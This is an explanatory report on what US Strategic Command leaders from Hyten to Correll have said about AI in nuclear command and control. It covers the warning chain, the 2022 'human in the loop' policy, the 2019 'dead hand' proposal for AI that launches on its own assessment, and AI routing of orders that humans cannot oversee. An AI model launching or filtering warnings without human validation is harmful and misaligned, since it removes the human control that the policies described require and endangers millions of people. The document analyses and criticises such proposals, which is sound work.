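# US Strategic Command leaders on AI in nuclear command and control

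## The commander's role and where AI could enter nuclear command and control

The officers who have led US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which is responsible for American nuclear forces, say publicly that artificial intelligence may speed the advice a president receives in a nuclear crisis. They also say that a person will decide whether to use a nuclear weapon.

The practical significance of the second statement depends on what happens before the president decides. By then, other people and many machines have already detected something, judged what it is and narrowed the possible responses.

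### The president, the commander and the network

Only the president can order the use of American nuclear weapons. The National Security Council first put this rule in writing in 1948, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons*, which attributes the power largely to policy tradition. The Congressional Research Service attributes it to the president's constitutional role as commander in chief. Under either explanation, neither the generals nor Congress can overrule the order. Officers may refuse an illegal order, but the Congressional Research Service says doubts about legality would more likely lead to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal.

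The STRATCOM commander advises the president, draws up the plans and carries out the order. In written answers before his confirmation, which appear in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll*, the present commander listed six responsibilities that the Pentagon's command plan assigns to the post. Nuclear operations is one, and the network that informs the president and transmits his orders is another. Four officers have held the job since late 2016:

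- General John Hyten, Air Force: November 2016 to November 2019
- Admiral Charles Richard, Navy: November 2019 to December 2022
- General Anthony Cotton, Air Force: December 2022 to December 2025
- Admiral Richard Correll, Navy: since December 5, 2025

The U.S. Air Force's official biography, *General Anthony J. Cotton*, lists Cotton's dates. Correll, a career submariner, had been Cotton's deputy, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New STRATCOM Boss Stresses Deterrence in ‘Tech-Saturated’ World*.

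Nuclear command and control (NC2) is the president's exercise of authority over nuclear weapons. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the sensors, networks, command posts, procedures and people that make this possible. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, calls NC2 the ways and NC3 the means (Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*). The distinction matters for any promise about AI because a president can keep all of his authority under NC2 while software takes over a large part of the work inside NC3.

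NC3 is also very large. In May 2025, the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) cited an estimate of 204 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. In January 2026, its *Defense Primer* (2026) gave an estimate of 250, presumably because of a different counting method. Most of these systems serve both conventional and nuclear forces, so an AI tool that the Pentagon adopts for conventional operations may end up supplying information to nuclear operations.

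Responsibility for NC3 used to be spread across the Pentagon. On October 3, 2018, the secretary of defense, Jim Mattis, made his deputy and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff accountable for NC3 as a whole and divided the work beneath them. Hyten (2019) told the Senate in *Statement of John E. Hyten* that the STRATCOM commander is responsible for operating the network, setting its requirements and the systems engineering that makes its parts work together. A Pentagon under secretary kept responsibility for acquisition and manages the portfolio of programs. Hyten was also setting up an NC3 Enterprise Center at his headquarters to define what the next generation of the network must do.

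This is why the commander's views on AI affect what the Pentagon builds. If he wants software that sorts warning data, he can write it into the requirements, but he cannot buy it himself because the military departments generally hold the money for forces and equipment. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on the command reports that Congress provided about $594 million for STRATCOM's headquarters operations in 2026. The Congressional Budget Office expects the NC3 network to cost $154 billion between 2025 and 2034. A commander who calls for AI therefore has a strong say over the specification but depends on several other offices to get a working system.

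### From a missile launch to an order

A long-range missile fired from Russian territory would reach the United States in around 30 minutes, and one fired from a submarine closer to shore might take half that. If the president wants to respond before the missiles land, every step described below has to happen within that time. The Congressional Research Service cites some analysts who estimate that he would have less than 10 minutes to take in the information, review his options and decide.

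Infrared satellites detect a rocket's heat within minutes of liftoff (Cortino and Murphy 2026, *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*). Computers have sorted these signals since the 1970s, when warning satellites already used automatic recognition to separate missile plumes from background clutter, according to *On the Precipice* (Hays 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists. Today's warning software applies fixed rules to identify a launch and its trajectory, then passes the result to human operators for validation (Mishra and Reiner 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*). A classifier trained on past sensor data might be better at telling a missile from space debris or a solar reflection, but it may be much harder to inspect. A fixed rule gives the same answer to the same input every time,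 and an engineer can see why. Nuclear planners have historically prized both properties.

Confirming an attack takes more than one type of sensor. Ground radars in several places, including Alaska and Greenland, track the missile along its course, and the warning system compares their data with the satellites'. Specialists call this dual phenomenology, meaning confirmation by two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared and radar. This helps because something that fools a heat sensor, such as a glint of sunlight, is unlikely to fool a radar at the same moment. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, write that any alert requires at least two independent sensor systems to detect the threat.

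AI could merge the streams faster than people can. In a closely related public example, the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the US-Canadian command that warns of attack, has a tool called Pathfinder that combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into one picture. Mishra and Reiner cite NORAD reports that operators assess threats faster with it. But a shared picture is less definite than a formal finding that missiles are on their way, so Pathfinder is better evidence of AI being used alongside the warning chain than within it.

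Demand for this kind of fusion will probably grow. The Pentagon is moving from a few expensive warning satellites toward many cheaper ones, and Hays says the older satellites passed a strict nuclear certification that newer networks may lack. A person or program will have to decide how much weight to give the less certain data. Critics add that if one model merges both streams before a person looks at either, a single error in the model could mean the two sensors no longer serve as independent checks.

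In the next step, assessment, the Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment system gathers the sensor reports to establish whether an attack on North America, or on American forces or allies, is under way. Algorithms do much of the arithmetic to work out where each missile is heading, when it will arrive and what kind of threat it appears to be. Saltini and colleagues count this automated threat assessment among the functions already in use. AI could add context by comparing the tracks with intelligence reports, say on whether Russian mobile launchers had left their bases, and could estimate how likely the alarm is to be genuine.

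Officers then take the warning to a series of conferences over secure lines. In Hays's account, they weigh the warning data in an early session, the president and his senior advisers join a missile attack conference as the evidence gets stronger, and a final conference oversees the sending of orders. People can stop the process between sessions. In 1979, when a training tape at NORAD produced a false picture of a Soviet attack, officers convened a threat assessment conference but never went on to a missile attack conference. The STRATCOM commander gives advice during these calls. Hays suggests that AI could help here by simulating how an adversary might react to a given American move, much like a war game in near real time. He also expects that AI could leave time for a longer conference with more people by making the warning data clearer. But it could shorten the conference if advisers accepted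 its first answer as final, and Hays puts crisis recommendations that carry such authority under time pressure in his highest category of risk.

The president can reportedly choose a reply from a book of prepared war plans, which a military aide carries in the briefcase known as the football. If there is time, he can ask STRATCOM for other options. AI might draft these by matching surviving forces to targets and revising the matches as reports come in. Saltini and colleagues report that command centers, including STRATCOM's, already have decision-assistance software that quickly lays out options and their consequences. They describe AI that continuously generates and reranks strike options as a future possibility.

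To order a nuclear strike, the president identifies himself with codes from a card he carries. The Pentagon's command center and STRATCOM turn his choice into a short encrypted message and send it by several routes at once, including very-low-frequency radio that reaches submerged submarines. Software already helps compose these messages once a human has decided. Crews check the message against sealed codes, and critical steps require two people. Most of the weapons also have electronic locks, which designers meant to slow the process down. AI could reroute the message when jamming or damage blocks the usual routes. Hays rates that use a medium risk because a network that reconfigures itself might unintentionally cut a key decision-maker out of the conversation.

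Predictive maintenance supports every step in this sequence but is not itself a step. A model analyzes equipment records and flags an antenna or relay that is likely to fail. Mishra and Reiner list it among the support jobs that narrow AI tools now do, and Hays places it in his lowest risk category.

The strongest argument for speed is the 30-minute limit, but that limit applies only if the president wants to launch before the missiles arrive. Submarines at sea would probably survive a first strike, and bombers can leave their bases early in a crisis, so the president could wait. A war that grew out of a conventional conflict might give leaders days or weeks. Some analysts quoted by the Congressional Research Service would drop the option of prompt launch, since a president who cannot launch in haste has time for better information. Dropping it would also greatly reduce the need for AI that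 saves a few minutes. Others would keep it because they think having both prompt and delayed options strengthens deterrence.

### What is known to be in use

Published accounts disagree about how far AI has already entered this network. Saltini and colleagues think it highly likely that cutting-edge AI is being integrated. Part of their evidence is that OpenAI and Anthropic have agreements with the Energy Department and its nuclear weapons laboratories. This is weak evidence, since those laboratories design and maintain warheads and do not run the warning network. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems. This is hard to reconcile with Cotton's testimony six months earlier, in which he spoke of adopting machine learning into the nuclear systems architecture. The record better supports Hays's narrower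 position that STRATCOM is exploring AI but the United States has made no explicit policy decision to put it into the critical decision points of NC3.

The disagreement is partly over what "AI" means. Nuclear warning has used AI for decades if the term covers any program that recognizes patterns or applies expert rules. If it means only recent trained models, the public evidence is limited to support tasks and neighboring systems, and most of the network's details are secret.

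Those neighboring systems may matter as much as anything inside NC3. An intelligence analyst might use a language model to summarize reports on an adversary's forces, and the summary might shape a briefing that reaches the nuclear planners. Rules about the launch order would not cover this use of AI, and Shanahan warns that decision-makers could be unaware that AI had shaped what they were looking at.

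### In the loop and on the loop

A human is "in the loop" when a system cannot take a given step until a person acts, and "on the loop" when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. The difference is what happens if the person does nothing. If a missile crew does nothing, no missile leaves the silo, so the crew is in the loop. An operator who has to step in to stop software from sending an alert up the chain is on the loop.

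Each term describes a single step, and one network can contain both arrangements. It is hard to tell from public descriptions which one governs early warning. In Mishra and Reiner's account, operators validate what the software has found, which sounds like a human in the loop. Saltini and colleagues describe a system that classifies initial alerts and escalates them automatically at preset thresholds, with senior officials reviewing them afterwards, which is closer to a human on the loop.

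Since 2022, American policy has promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions on nuclear use, as quoted by the Congressional Research Service. The word "informing" means the promise also covers the warning and advice that come before an order. How much it covers there depends on which of those earlier steps count as critical, and on whether people who are short of time and inclined to trust the machine do more than approve what it shows them.

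## Hyten and Richard, 2016 to 2022: AI as part of modernization

Hyten and Richard said little in public about AI in nuclear command and control. Hyten's best-known comment is a short answer in an interview, and Richard's written testimony for 2021 mentions AI in one item of a list. Both men had an old network to replace, and when they mentioned AI in connection with the network, they treated AI as one of several things that might help. Breaking Defense's *Nuclear C3 Goes All Domain* (2020) described the network as largely analog, with some equipment in the Minuteman III missile command centers still running on 3.5-inch floppy disks.

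### Hyten's answer of April 2018

When a reporter asked how AI would affect NC3, Hyten said, "I think AI can play an important part." Philip Reiner and Alexa Wehsener, of the California think tank Technology for Global Security, later quoted this in *The Real Value of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command and Control* (2019) as a sign that the Pentagon was debating the matter internally, but they left out the rest of his answer.

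Breaking Defense's *STRATCOM’s Hyten On B-21, Columbia Class, NC3* (2018) reports remarks Hyten made at the Pentagon in April 2018. He said that anything nuclear "has to have people in place at critical points," adding, "There can be no mistakes and somebody has to check." In this case, he concluded, "there have to be humans in the loop." Pentagon policy at the time referred to humans either in the loop or on it, so he was choosing the stricter arrangement.

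He was also thinking of more than the launch order. Asked what goes through his mind when a missile alert comes in, he said he first wonders whether it is valid, and that this is "why you have humans at the radars and at the missile operations centers." By that account, the critical points begin with the sensors, well before anyone calls the president. But he did not list the critical points or say what AI's important part would be. He had just sent the chairman of the Joint Chiefs the requirements for the next NC3 system. Those requirements are secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether they included AI.

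Hyten's written testimony to the Senate in February 2019 is limited evidence of his views on AI in NC3. He mentioned AI as something China was pursuing, but not in the section on NC3. In that section he promised better "decision support tools to the President," in a passage about satellites and radio terminals. A decision support tool can be a clearer display or a better conference line, and nothing in the text suggests that Hyten meant more than that. When he wrote that "speed is essential," he was mostly complaining about how slowly the Pentagon buys things, rather than arguing for AI.

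AI did not come up in April 2019 either, when Hyten met reporters at the Space Symposium, a yearly conference in Colorado, but he described a related problem in certifying a new communications network (U.S. Strategic Command's *Space Symposium Media Roundtable* (2019)). The old network sent messages along a few hardened lines, which engineers could certify one by one. Hyten wanted a "near infinite number of pathways" through military satellites, commercial satellites and buried fiber, so that an adversary could never work out which one to cut. His staff objected that they had only ever certified point-to-point systems, and the president has to be able to trust the new one. "We don't know how to do that yet," Hyten said, though he thought there was time to find out. Trained software would be similarly hard to certify, since testers cannot try every input it might receive.

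### The "dead hand" proposal

In August 2019, while Hyten was still at STRATCOM, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two specialists who taught nuclear subjects to Air Force personnel, made a far more drastic proposal in an article titled *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*. The website War on the Rocks and Air University, the Air Force's education system, both published it.

Lowther and McGiffin started from what they called attack-time compression. Missiles had already cut warning time from the hours a Soviet bomber needed to half an hour or less. They thought hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles would cut it further, until a president had at most six minutes to decide. The network might not detect the attack, get a decision and send the order in time, so they argued that the United States might need a system "based on artificial intelligence, with predetermined response decisions."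 The president would decide in advance how to respond to each kind of attack. Software would then detect the attack, pick the matching response and direct the forces.

This would have given people a smaller role than they had in Perimeter, the Soviet system that gave the article its title. Perimeter required signs of a nuclear explosion and a loss of contact with the high command, and even then three officers in a bunker had to launch the rockets that carried the order (Field 2019, *Strangelove redux*, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists). Lowther and McGiffin wrote that their system would choose the response based on "its own assessment of the inbound threat."

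A person makes a decision under this scheme, but makes it before any attack. An official who built such a system could still say, with some truth, that a human decides on nuclear use, but not that a human was in the loop, because the system could launch after a warning without anyone acting.

Critics mostly disputed the step from short warning to automatic response. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, told Field that a country whose forces can survive a first strike can absorb some loss of warning time because it can always retaliate later. Lowther and McGiffin had considered this option and objected that it means accepting the first strike, which would kill many Americans and perhaps the leadership. An automatic launch would not prevent those deaths, since missiles already in the air would still land. An automatic system could add deterrence by persuading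 an adversary that a surprise attack would not prevent retaliation, though submarines at sea already do much of this.

Another objection was the lack of real training data. Horowitz pointed out that because no two countries have ever fought with nuclear missiles, an early-warning algorithm would depend entirely on simulated data. Lowther and McGiffin partly conceded this, noting that the program that mastered the board game Go had learned by playing repeatedly, which nuclear war does not allow. O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, added that a Go player can at least see the stones, whereas in a crisis the adversary would be feeding false data to American sensors and, once fighting started, destroying them. O'Brien questioned whether a system designed to be cautious enough to cope with such gaps would be any better than the people it replaced.

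Horowitz also worried about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgment. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty at a warning center, correctly judged that his system's report of five incoming American missiles was a false alarm. Horowitz feared that a future Petrov "doesn't use his judgment," or that there is no Petrov at all. Field describes a study of pilots who said they would not trust an automated engine-fire warning without other evidence. In the simulator they trusted it anyway, and afterwards they reported supporting evidence that had never existed. This finding also weakens the case for more modest uses of AI, because the pilots were in the loop the whole time.

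O'Brien also disputed the premise. Russia's new glide vehicle is harder to track than an ordinary long-range missile, but it is slower over a long flight, which gives the president more time. Cruise missiles fired from submarines off the coast had threatened Washington for decades. If the worry was that the president could not get an order out, O'Brien preferred mobile command posts or a presidential aircraft that can refuel in the air.

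O'Brien did not object to AI in intelligence work. In 1962 American intelligence had photographs of a Soviet cargo ship loading at a naval base known to store nuclear warheads, and others of the same ship unloading in Cuba. Analysts did not connect the two sets until January 1963, after the missile crisis was over. O'Brien thought software that made the connection in time would have been invaluable, and he wanted AI limited to that sort of job, as "a decision-aid, not the decision-maker itself."

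### Shanahan's refusal and Lowther's reply

Shanahan, who then ran the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, responded to the article at a Georgetown University conference in September 2019. "My immediate answer is 'No. We do not,'" he said, according to Breaking Defense's *No AI For Nuclear Command & Control* (2019). He described himself as a strong supporter of military AI who hesitated only about its use in nuclear command and control.

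One of his two reasons was that nuclear command and control is "the ultimate human decision," a principle that holds however good the software gets. The other was "the immaturity of technology today," which becomes a weaker reason as the technology improves. His center had no part in modernizing NC3, so his answer shows what the Pentagon's chief advocate of AI thought of automatic launch, but not what the engineers planned for warning or advice.

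Lowther (2019), in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, complained in October that critics had attacked a straw man, because AI was only one of four options. The others were forces better able to survive a first strike, a policy of striking first on strategic warning, and missiles placed near an adversary's borders to shorten its decision time too. This is accurate, and the original article did say that the choice among the four was not its main concern. But it went through the drawbacks of the other three and presented AI as the option that could overcome the problem. Field read it as clearly favoring AI.

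Lowther admitted that AI had serious limits, though he doubted that they would last, and he pointed out that nobody expects perfection from people. He argued that layers of security have prevented nuclear mistakes so far, and that any AI would need the same. This is sensible but hard to reconcile with his premise, because layers work by allowing the process to be stopped at each one, and stopping to check uses up the minutes that the system was meant to save.

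Reiner and Wehsener thought the argument over a dead hand was a distraction. They wrote that NC3 already included some AI, and that the useful questions were where more would be added, how much, and at what risk. They identified 99 NC3 systems from public sources and, after interviewing experts, judged that about 39 percent were plausible candidates for deep learning, a form of AI that learns patterns from large amounts of data. At the same rate, the largest estimate of the network's size, 240 systems, would include more than 93 candidates. Their examples were mostly radios and signal processing, far from any launch decision, and none of the designers they spoke to had said they planned to use deep learning there. They worried that errors could accumulate as many small systems, each with some chance of error, passed their output up the chain, and that nobody might know how unreliable the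 information at the top had become.

### The link to conventional command networks

Hyten left STRATCOM in November 2019 to become vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The Pentagon was then starting Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2) to link the sensors and forces of all the services through shared data. In the interview that Breaking Defense published in February 2020, Hyten said NC3 and JADC2 would shape each other. He called them "intertwined" because NC3 would operate in significant elements of JADC2, but said NC3 would also run on separate systems "because of the unique nature of the nuclear business." He did not specify which parts would be separate.

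In *'Skynet' Revisited*, an article for the Arms Control Association, Klare (2020) concluded that the automated tools of conventional command would serve as a model for nuclear command, become part of it, or both. He also concluded that in a crisis, data from the conventional fighting would flow automatically into the computers that assess the nuclear threat, which could push forces to a higher state of alert.

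Klare's point about data follows fairly directly from what Hyten said. His point about automated tools also depends on his own expectation that JADC2 would begin by merging sensor data and later add software that narrows a commander's options. Hyten was talking about shared networks and did not mention algorithms that recommend a response. If JADC2 did add such software, the nuclear side could end up using it without anyone separately deciding to adopt it. Klare thought that people might keep the final authority to launch while machines did most of the judging of the enemy's intentions and most of the narrowing of possible responses. His example was a sudden movement of enemy troops, which might mean an attack or a routine rotation. An analyst who follows the politics can often tell which, but software may treat the movement as an attack.

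Richard went further than Hyten on the overlap between conventional and nuclear command and control. He told the Senate Armed Services Committee on March 8, 2022, that "you can't" keep the two separate: "We never have, and we will never be able to achieve that" (C4ISRNET's *How JADC2 is improving nuclear command and control* (2022)). He was defending integration, but the overlap also makes it harder to keep a promise about AI that applies only to nuclear systems.

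### What Richard said about AI

Richard's clearest statement on AI is in his written testimony of April 2021. He described four lines of effort, or "vectors," for modernizing NC3 (Richard (2021), in *Statement of Charles A. Richard*):

- acquisition programs that already had budgets
- demonstrations, experiments and tests of new technology
- changes to policies, postures and procedures
- wider use of what he called "critical technology enablers," among them artificial intelligence, digital engineering and computer simulation

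He did not say what the AI would do. The other two items on the fourth line are engineering methods for designing and testing a system, so he may have meant that AI would help build the network rather than run inside it. The NC3 section does not discuss human control of AI.

Richard also told the senators that NC3 modernization was a process of continuous, incremental improvement, not a product with a long service life like a missile. That is probably the right way to run a network, but it means that AI could be added through a series of small upgrades, and Congress would not be asked to approve it all at once.

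He saw danger in fast decisions by China but did not apply that reasoning to the American network. In the same testimony, he warned that China's networked systems would allow "skip-echelon decision-making," in which orders bypass levels of command. He also found China's shift toward launching on warning unsettling because its immature forces and the short time to assess an attack raised the chance of error.

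Richard's spoken testimony adds little. At his confirmation hearing in October 2019, he listed AI with hypersonic weapons and quantum technology as things the country would have to defend against (Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Consider the Nomination of Vice Admiral Charles A. Richard* (2019)). He wanted to "redesign, reconceive" NC3, and one of his two main worries was finding enough people able to think the problem through. In his opening remarks to the Senate in April 2021, he discussed China, Russia and aging weapons but did not mention AI (transcript from U.S. Strategic Command (2021)). Richard may well have had firm views on where human judgment must come between the software and the president, but he did not include them in these prepared statements.

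### "Informing and executing"

The Biden administration made the formal commitment in its Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, two months before Richard left. The review requires a human in the loop "for all actions critical to informing and executing decisions ..." to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons. Breaking Defense had reported that by 2019 the Pentagon's usual phrase for AI in weapons was "human on the loop," so the review set a stricter standard for nuclear decisions.

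A rule that covered only "executing" would apply only after the president had chosen. That would be enough to forbid the system Lowther and McGiffin described, which would carry out a nuclear strike without human action. "Informing" extends the rule to the work before that choice, which Shanahan lists in his 2025 article as assessment, review and consultation. If software reported 200 incoming missiles straight to the president and no officer had validated the tracks, it would break the rule, even though the president would still make the decision himself.

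Other cases are harder, such as a program that might discard a faint signal as clutter before any operator sees it. If the signal came from a real missile, the president would be as badly informed as he would be by a false alarm. But people cannot look at everything a sensor picks up, so some filtering cannot count as "critical," and the review does not specify how much.

Hyten's "critical points" of 2018 had the same gap, but he did say that the person was there to check. To check a warning, an officer needs some evidence not already processed by the same software and enough time to examine it, and the sentence in the review guarantees neither.

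## Cotton, 2022 to 2025: faster advice, human decision

Anthony Cotton said much more in public about AI in nuclear command than Hyten or Richard had. In a press briefing, a speech, a think-tank interview and written testimony between August 2024 and March 2025, he argued that AI should help commanders advise the president sooner and that people should keep making the decisions.

Neither Cotton nor the Senate Armed Services Committee mentioned AI in *Advance Policy Questions for General Anthony J. Cotton*, from his 2022 confirmation, although eleven of the 125 questions he answered were on NC3. He came closest in an answer on missile warning, where he favored using sensors from outside the traditional warning system because more real-time data would help commanders recommend a proportional response.

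### No WOPR in Omaha

On August 13, 2024, during STRATCOM's annual deterrence conference, Cotton told reporters that AI could help people analyze large amounts of intelligence and surveillance data. He added that if they visited his headquarters, they would "not see a WOPR there" (The Washington Times, 2024). The WOPR is the computer in the 1983 film *WarGames* that takes control of American missiles and nearly starts a nuclear war.

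His wording was unclear, but his reason seems to have been that people would not understand how a machine's decision might play out in a conflict. He applied this to conventional as well as nuclear weapons, which went further than Pentagon policy, though he offered it as an opinion, not a rule. He hoped that adversaries agreed, but they might not have. A White House official had said in June that China rejected the American position that autonomous systems should be kept out of any nuclear launch decision.

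Cotton rejected the idea of a WOPR, which the Pentagon was not proposing to build, but he did not say in that remark how much of the sorting and judging before a launch decision he would give to software.

### The speech of October 2024

Cotton gave his fullest account on October 28, 2024, to a conference in Omaha for people who build and run the military's intelligence networks (Cotton (2024), in *2024 Department of Defense Intelligence Information System worldwide conference keynote address*). He said STRATCOM was developing "AI-enabled human-led decision support tools" so leaders could respond to complex situations when time was short. He did not name any of these tools or say where in the network they would go.

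Cotton spent more time on data than on AI. Software can only combine records it can access and read, and he complained that STRATCOM still struggled to use all its sources. Offices stored data in different formats, systems waited a long time for security approval to operate, and staff still entered some information by hand. He wanted data owners to treat their data as "communal assets for the whole of government." Otherwise, he warned, leaders might make decisions with incomplete or contradictory information. He admitted that the command had "a long way to go," which suggests that much of the AI he described was still only planned in late 2024.

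Cotton also expected AI to strengthen deterrence, partly because American technological superiority would make adversaries less certain in their calculations. But that superiority could also weaken deterrence. The Washington Times had reported testimony to a congressional commission that AI would help track mobile missiles and submarines. An adversary that feared the United States could find its retaliatory forces would have a reason to use them early.

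Cotton said that AI would improve decision-making, "but we must never allow artificial intelligence to make those decisions for us." In context, "those decisions" could cover much more than the order to launch, such as an officer's decision to declare a warning valid or a planner's decision to leave an option out of a briefing. He did not say whether he meant to include them.

He then asked for research into three risks. The first was "cascading effects," similar to the accumulating errors that Reiner and Wehsener had worried about in 2019. The second was unexpected behavior, which could appear in a crisis because the data would be unlike any used in testing. The third was "indirect integration of AI into nuclear decision-making processes."

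Cotton gave no example of indirect integration, but suppose an intelligence agency uses a trained model to look for missile launchers in satellite pictures, to help with conventional targeting. The model mistakes a convoy of fuel trucks for mobile launchers leaving their base and enters them in a shared database. A STRATCOM officer using that database for a different purpose reports that the adversary is dispersing its nuclear forces, and the commander advises the president to put bombers on alert. The model's error has then reached the president as fact, even though STRATCOM itself used no AI and nobody approved the model for nuclear work.

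The data sharing that Cotton wanted would make this more likely, because it would carry the output of many tools into places their designers never considered. Marking each record to show that software had made the identification would help. But an officer at the end of a long chain might see only a summary, and Cotton did not say how STRATCOM would track where its information came from.

### Where the sentence ends

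Press reports of the speech differ from the official transcript on one much-quoted line. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI ‘Will Enhance’ Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss* quoted Cotton as wanting "a human decision in the loop to maximize the adoption of these capabilities." Breaking Defense's *AI has role to play in protecting American nuclear C2 systems* (2024) reported that a human must stay involved because this will maximize adoption.

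In STRATCOM's transcript, the sentence ends at "loop." The next one begins "To maximize the adoption of these capabilities" and says that the command must become "a data-centric organization." The two versions have the same words and differ only in where they place Cotton's pause.

If the reporters were right, Cotton defended human control as a way to get more AI accepted, so a later commander could drop it once people trusted the software. The transcript, if accurate, shows that he considered human control a requirement in itself and wanted better data because he wanted to adopt AI.

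The transcript is probably right, but it contains errors. It has "Voltus" for VAULTIS, the Pentagon's acronym for its seven data goals, and "unattended consequences" where Cotton presumably said "unintended." The transcriber could also have misplaced a full stop. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) also ends the quotation at "loop," though its reporter may have copied the transcript. Wherever the sentence ended, Cotton had just said, without attaching a purpose or condition, that AI must "never" make the decisions.

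### The reaction, and Cotton's answer

The speech drew headlines and some hostile comment on social media. In *Why the US General In Charge of Nuclear Weapons Said He Needs AI*, 404 Media complained that Cotton had relied on "vague buzzwords" and that nobody could tell what he was talking about because so much of the nuclear network is secret. The criticism was fair, because although secrecy would explain why he left out technical details, he could still have said what kinds of job the software would do.

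Alex Wellerstein, a specialist in nuclear secrecy at the Stevens Institute of Technology, told 404 Media that he took Cotton to mean systems that analyze information, not systems that launch missiles. He suggested replacing "AI" with "computer analysis" to see how ordinary most of the speech was. He said that an algorithm that searched satellite data for missile launches and worked out where the missiles were heading would surprise no one, and that using machine learning to build it would not necessarily make it scarier.

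Wellerstein worried about how people would learn to spot AI's mistakes. In 1960 a warning radar mistook the moon rising over Norway for a Soviet attack. Operators in such cases did not always know the cause at the time, but they knew the equipment was fallible. Engineers could later find the specific fault, and operators then read the system differently. With a trained model, engineers may be able to describe the kinds of error it makes without fully understanding why it makes them. Wellerstein hoped for rigorous testing, and he wanted both operators and decision-makers to know these errors well. This goes beyond keeping a human in the loop, because that person may not know when to doubt the machine.

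Cotton replied on November 19 at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. He said he had read that he wanted AI to make the nuclear decision, and "that's absolutely not what I said" (CSIS's *Sea, Land, Air, and NC3* (2024)). He said STRATCOM did not have a WOPR, the computer in the film *WarGames*, and never would. But he added that if STRATCOM could not use AI to save "the terabytes of data that would otherwise hit the floor," it might as well move into a building with rotary phones.

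This time he named some jobs AI could help with: speeding up work on intelligence and surveillance products, keeping track of the status of his own forces, and planning. If the president told him what he wanted done, Cotton would rather ask for a couple of minutes than a couple of hours to come back with options.

This was the most specific case Cotton made for speed. He seems to have had in mind a crisis slower than a missile attack, in which the president wants something the existing plans do not provide. Faster planning would help there because the president could reject the first set of options and ask for another. A missile takes half an hour to arrive, so a president under attack could not wait a couple of hours for new options and would probably choose from plans drawn up in advance.

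But planners presumably spend part of those hours catching mistakes, such as a target that has moved or a missile path that crosses a neutral country. If software drafts the options in two minutes while the president waits on the line, officers have about two minutes to check them. The time saved would do more for safety if officers used some of it to check the options, but Cotton did not say they would.

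Cotton also distinguished planning from decision-making and wanted AI only for planning. The two are hard to separate, because a president usually chooses among the options he is given. If a program ranks a limited strike so low that it never reaches the briefing, it has affected the decision. Cotton did describe two roles for people. He spoke of giving his planners "validated data that comes from someone," and he said the aim was not to have a machine present forces to the president. Neither guarantees that anyone examines how the software got from the data to the options.

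The moderator asked how the Pentagon's general principles on responsible AI applied to a command with nuclear weapons. Cotton said STRATCOM was working in line with them, and that he was probably one of the first combatant commanders to write an authoritative document on the "do's and don'ts" of AI for his command. He did not tell the audience what they were. The document might answer many questions that his speeches leave open.

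### Biden and Xi

Cotton spoke just after Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Peru. According to a White House account quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *STRATCOM Boss* (2024), both presidents wanted to keep "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." This was a change for China, which had turned down limits on AI in its nuclear forces at talks in Geneva that May.

The agreed wording is narrower than the 2022 American policy because it does not cover "informing" the president. It would rule out a system that launched weapons by itself, the case Cotton repeatedly illustrated with WOPR, but it would not rule out software that assessed a warning and recommended a response.

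### Choosing a route for the order

On March 5, 2025, two Air Force generals and a Space Force colonel discussed the next generation of NC3 at a conference. They did not speak for Cotton, but the Air Force supplies most of the network, about 68 percent according to Cotton and about three quarters according to Andrew Gebara, one of the generals.

The most concrete proposal came from Major General Ty Neuman, then director of plans and requirements at Air Force Global Strike Command, which runs the bombers and land-based missiles. He wanted AI to find the "fastest and most secure pathway" for a message from the national leadership to the forces (Air & Space Forces Association's *Next-Generation NC3* (2025)). He said signals would be going in a hundred directions, some of the paths might be compromised, and a human operator would not be able to tell which.

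Neuman also insisted on a human in the loop, because AI is only as good as its data and the data might be corrupt. He described the human's job as making sure the message was right, so a person would check the words of the order while software chose the route. By Neuman's account, the person could not judge the choice of route and would at best be on the loop for it.

A bad choice of route is unlikely to produce a false order, because crews can check the codes in a message however it reaches them. It could delay or lose a real order, though sending the order by several routes at once, as the network does now, limits the damage from any one of them. Cotton had told the CSIS audience that nuclear officers must know when to shoot, that the order is authentic, and when to stop. A delay would probably be most dangerous if the president had called off a strike and the message to stop was late.

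The 2022 policy requires a human in the loop for actions critical to "executing" the president's decision, and getting the order to the forces seems to qualify. Neuman's proposal could meet that requirement if a person had to release the message before the software routed it, but not if the policy also requires a person to approve the route, which Neuman thought was beyond human ability.

Gebara, who was responsible for nuclear matters on the Air Force staff, told people not to worry about AI. He said a human, the president, would always decide whether to use the weapons. His promise was clear about the launch decision but did not address the routing that Neuman had just described.

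### The testimony of March 2025

Three weeks later, Cotton told a Senate subcommittee in his yearly posture statement that STRATCOM would use AI and machine learning "to enable and accelerate human decision-making" (Cotton 2025, *Statement of General Anthony J. Cotton*). He said it needed data scientists who knew AI and could work at several levels of classification. He also saw opportunities to use digital engineering to "bridge the gap" toward adopting AI in the nuclear systems architecture.

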